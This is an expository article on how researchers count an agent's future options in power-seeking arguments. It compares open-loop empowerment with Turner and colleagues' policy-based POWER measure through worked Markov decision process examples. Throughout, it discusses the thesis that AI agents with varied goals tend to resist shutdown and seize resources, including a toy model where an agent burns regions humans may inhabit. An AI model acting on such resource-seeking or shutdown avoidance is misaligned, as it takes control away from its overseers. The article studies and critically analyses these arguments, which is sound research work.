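# Open-loop and policy-based ways of counting an agent's future options in power-seeking arguments

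## What power-seeking arguments count

Power-seeking arguments concern the risks of artificial intelligence. They start from the observation that staying in operation, having resources and having choices left help with almost any goal. Their proponents infer that capable agents with very different goals will tend to do similar things, such as resist shutdown and gain control over their surroundings. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some result, such as a chess program or a company.

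Much of the reasoning in power-seeking arguments depends on the phrase "keeping options open", and so on how many options an agent has. Researchers count these options in at least three ways, which do not always give the same number.

### The argument and its origins

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so the robot would score any action that lets this happen as very bad, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). More space, time, energy and matter would also help the robot, since they help with almost any goal.

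Chess is only a harmless-looking example. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) extended the argument to almost any simple goal, except for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, which he considered irrelevant to most real systems. That may well be right, but it makes the claim one about most goals, so the argument also needs a way of counting goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and turned the idea into a general thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, there are several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.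 J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, describes this position as humble about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

Survival is the simplest case. Bostrom argues that an artificial agent has reason to survive if it has a goal that extends into the future and could help achieve that goal by still existing, even if it doesn't care about its own existence. He and Omohundro rarely used the word "power", but later writers used it often. Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that survival, resources and information all count as power, because each leaves an agent better able to pursue its goals.

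Put in terms of options, the argument has four steps:

1. Many different final goals are served by the same means.
2. Keeping options open is one of those means.
3. Shutdown removes options.
4. So agents with many different goals would avoid shutdown.

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) therefore divides Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what is useful and a claim about what agents will pursue. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same point about staying switched on. Even if staying on serves one of an agent's goals, showing that it serves the agent's goals as a whole requires assumptions about what the other goals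 are and how much each weighs.

Formal models close this gap by assuming that the agent maximises a single reward function that already contains everything it cares about, including its scruples. Such an agent resists shutdown if resisting is its only best action. The difficulty is then to say which reward functions are likely. Some functions in the pool heavily penalise resisting the operators, and the conclusion depends on how large a share of the pool they make up.

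The claim that shutdown removes options is better supported. Tarsney observes that a destroyed agent has only one strategy left, which is to do nothing. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so survival offers every option that destruction does, and usually more. But Bostrom notes that software can run as several copies or move between machines, so a software agent may lose very few options when it loses one particular body.

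That comparison needs no measure of options, because one set contains the other. Few real choices are like that because, as Tarsney says, most actions close off some possibilities that other actions would have left open. Someone who trains as a surgeon gives up careers that stay open to someone who trains as a pilot, and vice versa. To say which of them has kept more options open, one has to count or weigh the options. Predicting what an agent will do from the claim that keeping options open is useful therefore requires a measure, and the informal versions of the argument don't supply one.

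### The terms

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, and transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent's history affects them only if the state includes a record of it. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, and modellers often use one to represent shutdown.

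A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The name is a little misleading, since a high discount rate means a patient agent. When $\gamma = 1/2$, a reward two steps away is worth a quarter of the same reward now, and when $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth about 98 per cent. The horizon, which may be infinite, is the number of future steps a model includes.

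A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It is stationary if it always acts the same way in the same state, whatever the time and whatever happened before. With $k$ actions available in each of $n$ states there are $k^n$ such policies. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$, under reward function $R$, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

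An optimal policy is one that makes this sum as large as possible.

The schools of measurement also differ in whether they assume an open-loop or a closed-loop agent. An open-loop agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out regardless of what it observes, while a closed-loop agent chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. On a slippery floor, where a step to the right sometimes lands the agent on the left, a closed-loop agent can notice the slip and correct it, but an open-loop agent continues with its planned actions. When nothing is random, an agent that knows the rules can work out in advance everything it would observe, so a closed-loop agent has no advantage.

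### A walk of three steps

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line of numbered positions and moves three times, each time one place left or right. No move fails.

The $2^3 = 8$ sequences of moves each trace a different path, but they lead to only four end points: −3, −1, 1 and 3. One sequence ends at −3, three at −1, three at 1 and one at 3.

We can also describe the same agent by its policies. It may have to choose between two actions at any of five positions, from −2 to 2, so there are $2^5 = 32$ stationary policies. Together, they produce only six of the eight paths, leaving out "right, left, left" and its mirror image, "left, right, right". To follow "right, left, left", the agent must go right from 0 on its first move and left from 0 on its third, and a stationary policy cannot do both. Six policies are enough to produce the six paths. Each of the other 26 repeats one of those paths,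 because it differs from one of the six policies only at positions where the agent never has to choose.

The same small walk offers eight, six or four options, depending on how they are counted, or 32 if every rule counts whether or not it makes a difference. As the agent moves, the counts shrink at different speeds. In the table, the column for stationary policies counts only those that would have made the moves so far. The last column shows the average reward of the best end point still within reach, when each end point's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

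| Moves so far | Paths left, fixed sequences | Paths left, stationary policies | End points left | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Right | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Right, left | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Right, right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The row for "right, left" differs from the others because the agent is back at 0 with one move left. A fixed sequence could still take it either way, but a stationary policy that went right from 0 the first time must go right again.

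Whether the two missing paths matter depends on the agent's goal. Suppose each position has a fixed reward, which the agent collects every time it arrives there, with later rewards discounted. "Right, left, left" visits 1, 0 and −1. It beats "right, left, right" only if −1 has a higher reward than 1, and it beats "left, right, left" only if 1 has a higher reward than −1. Both can't be true, so no reward function over positions makes "right, left, left" strictly best. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets aside some behaviour in MDPs for the same reason. In one example, an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them, and alternating is never strictly better than staying in the state with the higher reward.

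The case is different when a goal depends on the path taken. An agent that must visit 1 and then finish at −1, for example, needs the path that its stationary policies leave out. The usual fix is to add information to the state. If the state records the step number as well as the position, the agent must decide in six situations, so it has 64 stationary policies, which together produce all eight paths. This changes only the description, not the line or the agent's abilities, which is a reason to be a little wary of any bare count of options.

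### Counting and weighing

Three families of measure roughly correspond to the three counts. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into a later state, and its standard form is open-loop. In this example it is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits rather than 3, because several of the eight action sequences end in the same state. POWER, which Turner and colleagues define, is policy-based. It takes the value of the best policy for each reward function, suitably normalised, and averages it over many reward functions. A reachable set contains the states an agent can get to.

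Empowerment and reachable sets count each distinguishable result an agent can produce, however little anyone might want it. POWER weights options by their value, as the last column of the table illustrates. With $n$ end points in reach, the average best reward is $n/(n+1)$. Going from four end points to three reduces the count by a quarter but lowers the average best reward by only 0.05, and going from a thousand to 999 would lower it by almost nothing. A measure of this kind therefore gives little reason to hoard options without limit, at least when rewards are independent and evenly spread.

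Weighing also makes the result depend on which goals are averaged. A first step to the right and a first step to the left each leave three end points, and neither set contains the other, so counting ranks the two steps equally. But if every reward function in the average rewards only finishing at 3, the agent can still get the full reward after stepping right and can get none after stepping left.

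The same example can include shutdown if the agent first chooses between walking and a switch that turns it off permanently. Being off is then a fifth outcome. If the rewards for all five are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so four in five reward functions favour walking. This is a simple version of the power-seeking argument, and it gives the expected answer.

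The figure of four in five comes from counting the end points as four outcomes and being off as one. If we counted only whether the agent finished left or right of its starting point, there would be three outcomes (left, right and off), and the share of goals that favour walking would drop to two in three. Most goals favour walking under either count, but the size of the majority depends on what we choose to count as a separate outcome, and facts about the agent and the line don't determine that choice.

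The answers to three questions about power-seeking depend on the choice of measure. The first is which actions most goals favour, and whether those actions leave more options. The second is whether an agent would avoid shutdown under each way of counting, or only when the model represents shutdown in a particular way. The third is what happens when other agents act too, since one agent's options may then depend on what the others do. Bostrom wrote that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

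## Counting what fixed action sequences can bring about

Good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available, which they call mobility. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, saw the same pattern in chimpanzees that compete for rank and people who try to get rich. They proposed empowerment as a general measure of an agent's available options and summed up the strategy as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

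Klyubin and his colleagues wanted to count only the differences an agent can reliably make. The number of available actions doesn't measure this, because an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result controls nothing, and in a noisy world one action can have several results. To count these differences, they used information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study how much information a noisy communication line can carry.

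### From entropy to channel capacity

The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a guaranteed outcome has 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

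$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains in $Y$ once we know $X$. Suppose an agent steps left or right on a slippery floor, and one step in ten takes it the wrong way. If it picks its direction by tossing a fair coin, its final position has 1 bit of entropy. Once we know which way it meant to go, 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information between action and position is 0.53 bits. If the agent always steps right, the mutual information is 0 because its choice carries no information.

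Mutual information therefore depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

On the slippery floor an even split is best, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. If half of all steps went the wrong way, it would be 0. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that capacity describes repeated use of a channel. An agent that takes a single step doesn't have "0.53 bits of choice" in any very concrete sense.

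### Empowerment over $n$ steps

To get from communication to control, Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as the channel. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions, and the output is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them. The $n$-step empowerment of a starting state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

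If the agent can see the whole state, $S_n$ is the state it ends up in. The maximum is taken over probability distributions on whole action sequences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) state in *Keep Your Options Open* that the measure is open-loop and that the actions are chosen "blindly". The distribution is used only for measurement, since empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

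The formula becomes much simpler when nothing is random. The action sequence then fixes the end state, so $H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n) = 0$ and the mutual information is just the entropy of the end state. Entropy is highest when all the possible end states are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each end state and choosing evenly among those. With $\mathcal{R}_n(s)$ for the set of distinguishable states the agent can be in after exactly $n$ steps,

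$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}_n(s)|$$

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, derive this result, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates it as a lemma.

This is where the 2 bits for the three-step walk come from. An agent that chose evenly among all eight sequences would get only 1.81 bits, because it would finish at the middle end points more often than at the outer ones. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a more extreme case, in which 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing evenly gives about 0.08 bits, but empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can reach either state.

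A terminal state scores 0 bits at every horizon, since it has only one possible outcome and $\log_2 1 = 0$. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling being eaten by a predator as such a state, since all actions then have the same effect. The state just before a terminal state can still score well. In a three-state example from Jung and colleagues, one state is inescapable and a neighbouring state offers two distinct outcomes. Most long action sequences from the neighbour end in the inescapable state, so weighting every sequence equally would reduce the effective number of options there from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five. The score instead uses the weighting that maximises it, which keeps the number at 2. A living agent can also score 0, for example a passenger locked in a moving train with no working controls.

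An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an endless grid, where it can move in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere. An immovable box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now bring about some 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can't see the pushable box, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent's actions still move the box.

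### Computing it

When outcomes are random, researchers usually find the best distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. For a finite number of sequences and end states, it works like this:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence $a$, calculate how much its results differ from the average results under the current probabilities:
$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}$$
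3. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of $d(a)$, which is the current estimate of empowerment, hardly changes.

Each round shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results. In the three-step walk, the one sequence that ends at 3 starts with $d = 3$ bits, so step 3 multiplies its probability by 8. Each of the three sequences that end at 1 has $d \approx 1.42$ bits and a multiplier of 8/3. After rescaling, all four end points have probability 1/4, so one round is enough to find the 2 bits. Noisy worlds generally take many more rounds.

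The trouble is that the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes. With $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^n$ sequences of $n$ steps. Five actions make 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

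A deterministic world is easier because one can find the reachable states one step at a time, without listing the sequences. For harder cases, Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and colleagues that approximates empowerment over a longer horizon. It keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, extends those from where they end, and repeats.

### Why count this way

The best argument for empowerment is that it needs no goals. It depends only on what the agent's actions do and what its sensors pick up, so the same formula covers a bacterium, a robot and a person. Nobody has to decide which reward functions are likely or how to weigh them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites this as an advantage over POWER. The paper adds that POWER can be high through luck alone, in a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does. Empowerment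 in such a state is 0 if the agent's actions change nothing.

Empowerment is also local, meaning that an agent can estimate it from its own sensors and a model of the next $n$ steps, without a map of the whole world. This mattered to Klyubin and colleagues because natural selection gives animals little feedback, and they were looking for something else that could guide animals towards useful behaviour.

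Researchers choose the open-loop form largely for convenience, because it lets them treat each action sequence as a single input with no internal structure. Salge and colleagues describe the theory for that case as "well developed and long known". They guessed that letting later actions respond to observations would change little in most settings.

There is some evidence that the measure picks out sensible states. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that moves on a 5-by-5 grid and goes astray on a fifth of its moves. Across the states they plotted, the effective number of outcomes ranged from about 5 to 16. It was higher near a waiting passenger and, with the passenger on board, near the destination. A taxi driver would head for the same places, though the calculation included nothing about fares or deliveries. Jung and colleagues also found that an agent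 that always moves towards higher empowerment will balance a pole.

These are cases where the useful states happen to offer more options. Salge and colleagues admit that if the state somebody wants has low empowerment, an agent that maximises empowerment won't go there. Power-seeking arguments are about agents that maximise something other than empowerment. To use empowerment in such an argument, one would have to show that agents with many different goals also head for states with high empowerment, which does not follow from the definition.

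### A model with goals and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, do give their agent a goal. Their universe consists of separate regions, one of which might be where humans live. In each region, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at every step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state.

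The paper's formal model is open-loop. A strategy is a complete list of actions, with a division of resources for each step, and it ends when the agent halts in every region. A strategy is feasible if the agent would have the resources for each action when the time came, and the agent takes the best feasible strategy. The agent loses nothing by fixing its actions in advance, because its world is deterministic and it knows the rules. The paper's introduction says that the agent selects a "policy", although that word suggests a rule for reacting to events.

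The results concern a region whose final state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for this region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and eventually replaces the ones it uses, much as solar panels make up for the energy used to build them. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. If the new resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy does so. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

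In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about a region, and the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it does care about the region, it still flips bits to 1 or burns them until at most one 0 is left, regardless of what the inhabitants might have preferred.

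The proofs don't rely on a measure of options. Extra resources never make a strategy infeasible, because the agent can leave them unused, so the best strategy with them is at least as good as the best strategy without them. The set of options with the extra resources contains the set without them, as in Tarsney's comparison of survival with destruction.

The theorems also apply to only one utility function at a time, and only where the resources would be useful under that function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources. That may be true, but it is their interpretation of the theorems, because the paper has no distribution over utility functions from which to derive a claim about most agents.

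Shutdown fits awkwardly into the empowerment model because the model treats the agent as outside the world it acts on, so no ordinary event in that world can destroy it. The paper suggests modelling death as the permanent loss of every action that has an effect, a state with 0 bits of empowerment, but calls this sort of device "somewhat ad hoc".

### What end states leave out

Utility in that model depends only on the final state, and standard empowerment depends only on the final sensor reading. Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for this in an appendix comparing it with POWER.

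Empowerment depends on a horizon of $n$ steps, which somebody has to choose. Nothing about the agent settles the choice, whereas POWER uses the discount rate, which is already part of the agent's objective. In a 10-by-10 maze, for example, one-step empowerment depends only on the walls right next to the agent. With a long enough horizon, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so all 100 cells score $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Klyubin and colleagues interpret $n$ as the agent's foresight, which seems reasonable for an insect or a small robot but less so for the far-sighted agents in power-seeking arguments.

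Letting $n$ grow without limit doesn't always help, because the score may never converge. Suppose a central room has one side room on the left and another on the right. The agent has to move at every step, and the side rooms lead only back to the centre. If it starts in the centre, it can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit. After an even number, it is always back in the centre, which gives 0 bits. That is the same score as being dead, even though the agent can keep choosing between left and right forever.

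The most serious objection is that the score misses how much control the agent has over its path. In a small version of an example that Turner and colleagues use, an agent passes through one of two middle rooms and then finishes in one of two final rooms. In the first building, each middle room leads to only one final room, while in the second, each leads to both. The two buildings have equal scores at every horizon, because there are always two places where the agent could be. But suppose there is a reward in one middle room and another in the final room that it doesn't lead to in the first building. The agent can collect both rewards in the second building but only one in the first.

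Defenders of empowerment can answer that it need not be measured from the final outcome alone. In a companion paper from 2005, also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv discuss turning a page with the left hand or the right. The same page shows afterwards, but what the reader feels and sees during the turn differs. Klyubin and colleagues then allow the whole sequence of sensor readings to replace the final one. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that one could adjust empowerment to handle their cases, perhaps by measuring the information between actions and the trajectories that stationary policies produce.

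Nothing is random in these examples, so each score is the logarithm of a count, and we can check how well the repairs work.

| Example | End states | Whole paths, fixed sequences | Whole paths, stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central room, 4 steps | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Central room, 5 steps | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| First building | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second building | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
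| Three-step walk | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2.58 bits |

Recording whole paths is enough to distinguish the two buildings. In the central room, though, the score for fixed sequences keeps growing with $n$, since every return to the centre brings a new choice. Restricting the agent to stationary policies stops this. In any finite deterministic world, if the paths of two stationary policies ever diverge, they do so before either policy has revisited a state. The number of paths therefore stops growing once $n$ reaches the number of states, and the horizon no longer has to be chosen arbitrarily. The discount rate still doesn't affect the score, so a choice a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one.

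These objections apply much more to the standard end-state score than to channel capacity itself. But repairing the score creates other problems. Once the options are policies, we are no longer counting fixed sequences, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* goes further with a closed-loop version, which scores at least as high as the standard one. Recording more can also make the measure worse at distinguishing states. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, every sequence would count as a separate outcome and all states would have the same score.

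Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for MDPs because they define it through optimal value. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* praises empowerment for needing no goals but also criticizes it for this, because we can't tell from a loss measured in bits what people can still achieve by their own standards.

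## Averaging what the best policy achieves over many goals

Turner and colleagues measure power by what an agent could achieve if it had various goals. This follows a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while someone who is tied up has little power because they can achieve few. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, supported this view on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, by noting that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

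In an MDP, the optimal value of a state under a reward function is the most reward an agent starting there can expect to collect. Averaging this value over many reward functions shows how well the agent could do across many goals. This average suits power-seeking arguments better than a count of end states, because those arguments are about agents that pursue goals.

### Visit distributions

The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state. Going left takes it to a hall, which leads to an upper room and a lower room. It can stay in the lower-left room indefinitely or move to the upper-left room, but from there it has to go straight back down. The right side has the same layout, except that the agent can stay in either room. It can never return to the start or cross to the other side, and nothing is random.

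For Turner and colleagues, the agent's options are its visit distributions. A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Suppose the agent starts in the lower-left room with $\gamma = 1/2$. If it stays there, its discounted visits to that room add up to $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots = 2$. If it alternates between the two rooms, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to the lower-left room and 2/3 to the upper one. The total is always $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a policy can only change how the visits are divided among the states.

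A policy's value is then the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. With a reward of 0.3 in the lower room and 0.9 in the upper room, staying is worth $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and alternating is worth $4/3 \times 0.3 + 2/3 \times 0.9 = 1$. Two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value under every reward function, so there is no reason to count them separately. Counting visit distributions instead of policies removes the redundancy among the 32 policies of the three-step walk. In the eight-state example, the agent has 96 stationary policies but only 11 visit distributions from the start: four on the left, six on the right and one for the terminal state.

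Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than all the others available from that state for some reward function and discount rate. Only five of the 11 visit distributions are non-dominated, two on each side and the terminal state. Alternating on the right is dominated because settling in the better room is always at least as good. Alternating on the left is non-dominated because the agent can't stay in the upper-left room and has to keep coming back to it.

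Dropping the dominated visit distributions never lowers the optimal value, because every reward function has a non-dominated visit distribution among its best options. If several tie for best, a tiny change to the rewards can make one of them strictly best, which means that one is non-dominated.

Each side now has two options, but the right side is better because the agent can spend all its time in either room there. On the left, it can visit the upper room at most every other step. Counting non-dominated options would not show this difference.

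### Why stationary policies are enough

Turner and colleagues count only what stationary policies can do, so their measure leaves out some behaviour. In the three-step walk, it left out "right, left, left". It also leaves out spending exactly two steps in the lower-right room and then moving up for good.

But no agent in this setting would do better by behaving that way. When it returns to a state, or remains in one, it faces the same actions, transition probabilities and rewards as before, and its future is still infinite, so whatever was best the first time is still best. If moving to the upper-right room is worthwhile, the agent should do it immediately rather than after two steps. Policies that change over time can't increase the optimal discounted value, which is a standard result about MDPs that Turner and colleagues use in their proofs.

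The argument fails if there is a deadline or if the goal depends on the path taken. In those cases, the theorems apply only if the state includes the missing information, such as the number of steps so far.

### From average optimal value to POWER

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer change. Suppose two rooms lead directly to the same corridor, and one of them has a higher reward on average. The agent has the same options next from either room, but the average optimal value is higher in the room with the higher reward. Subtracting the current state's reward, $R(s)$, fixes this.

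The other fault is that the sum grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A terminal state with an average reward of 1/2 has an average optimal value of 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 500 when $\gamma = 0.999$, although the agent can't do anything in either case. After the subtraction, the remaining steps have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. With both corrections, the measure is

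$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V_R^*$ is the optimal value and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the reward functions come. POWER is thus a weighted average of the rewards an agent will collect from the next step onwards, if it acts as well as possible for whichever reward function it turns out to have.

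The paper calculates POWER in three cases, assuming each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In one, the agent is in a terminal state and collects the same reward forever. A single draw averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. In another, the agent is in the lower-right room and can spend all its future steps in the better of two rooms. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

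The lower-left room takes a little more work. If that room has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If the upper room does, the agent alternates, so it is in the upper room on every odd-numbered step and back in the lower room on every even-numbered one. Either way, it collects the higher of the two rewards on odd steps and the lower room's own reward on even steps, which average 2/3 and 1/2. Each even step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the odd step before it, so POWER is

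$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

This falls from nearly 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which cares about little except the next step, to 7/12 for a very patient one.

| State | Average optimal value, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Average optimal value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | POWER, $\gamma = 0.5$ | POWER, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1.00 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
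| Lower-left room | 1.11 | 58.3 | 0.611 | 0.584 |
| Lower-right room | 1.17 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The same formula gives sensible results in the examples that were problems for empowerment. In the central room with two side rooms, empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits as the horizon grows. An agent that starts there visits the better side room on odd steps and returns to the centre on even ones, so its POWER is the same as in the lower-left room and approaches 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER also differs between the two buildings that have equal empowerment at every horizon. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and uniform rewards, POWER at the entrance is 2/3 in the building where each middle room leads to both final rooms, and 37/60, or about 0.62, in the building where each leads to only one.

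POWER still reflects luck as well as control, because subtracting $R(s)$ removes only the luck of the current reward. Under uniform independent rewards, a terminal state therefore scores 1/2 rather than 0, and this is the minimum. The maximum in a world of $n$ states is $n/(n+1)$, which an agent achieves if it can reach every state in one step and stay there. Under other distributions, even terminal states can have different scores.

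Using a discount rate still leaves some of the problems that come with a horizon. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states differ in POWER by at most $1-\gamma$ if an agent can move from either one to the other in a single step. In the 10-by-10 maze, a very patient agent therefore has almost the same POWER in every cell, just as long-horizon empowerment is the same everywhere. This seems less of a defect for POWER than for empowerment, since a patient agent loses very little by starting in one corner rather than another. But it means that POWER mostly picks out irreversible choices when agents are far-sighted.

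### Orbits and "most"

The figures above assume independent, uniform rewards, and choosing another distribution can give any ranking. For example, if the only reward function in the distribution rewards being in the terminal state, then the terminal state has the highest possible POWER. The claim that the right side gives more power than the left therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on picking a convenient distribution.

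Turner and colleagues look at what happens when rewards change places. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 to one of eight states and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight functions, one for each state that could have the reward. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, because one can apply the same permutation of states to all of its functions.

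State $s$ has at least as much POWER as state $s'$ for "most" distributions over reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give $s$ strictly more POWER as give $s'$ strictly more. The same definition works for optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a distribution.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in two ways: a tie is enough, and members that rate the two options equally aren't counted. In the orbit of eight, three functions make going left best, three make going right best, one makes the terminal state best, and one rewards only the start, which makes every action equally good. Left and right tie at three each, which still counts as "most" under this definition.

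A slightly more complex reward function breaks the tie. Suppose one state has a reward of 1, another has 0.8 and the other six have 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. There are 56 ways to place the two rewards. Going right is best for 25 of them, going left for 20 and entering the terminal state for 11. Going right is best more often than going left, although it is best for fewer than half of the functions. The definition compares only two things at a time, and Turner and colleagues point out that the members of an orbit that rank one pair of states as expected may differ from those that do so for another pair.

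### Why the larger set wins

The theorems require a way to compare the sizes of two sets of options that involve different states. Turner and colleagues say that one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states, and leaving the rest unchanged, turns every distribution in the second set into one in the first. In the eight-state example, swapping each left-hand state with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. The reverse isn't true, because nothing on the left corresponds to staying in the upper-right room.

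By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions from $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions, at every discount rate. The lower-right room therefore has at least as much POWER as the lower-left room for most distributions in every orbit.

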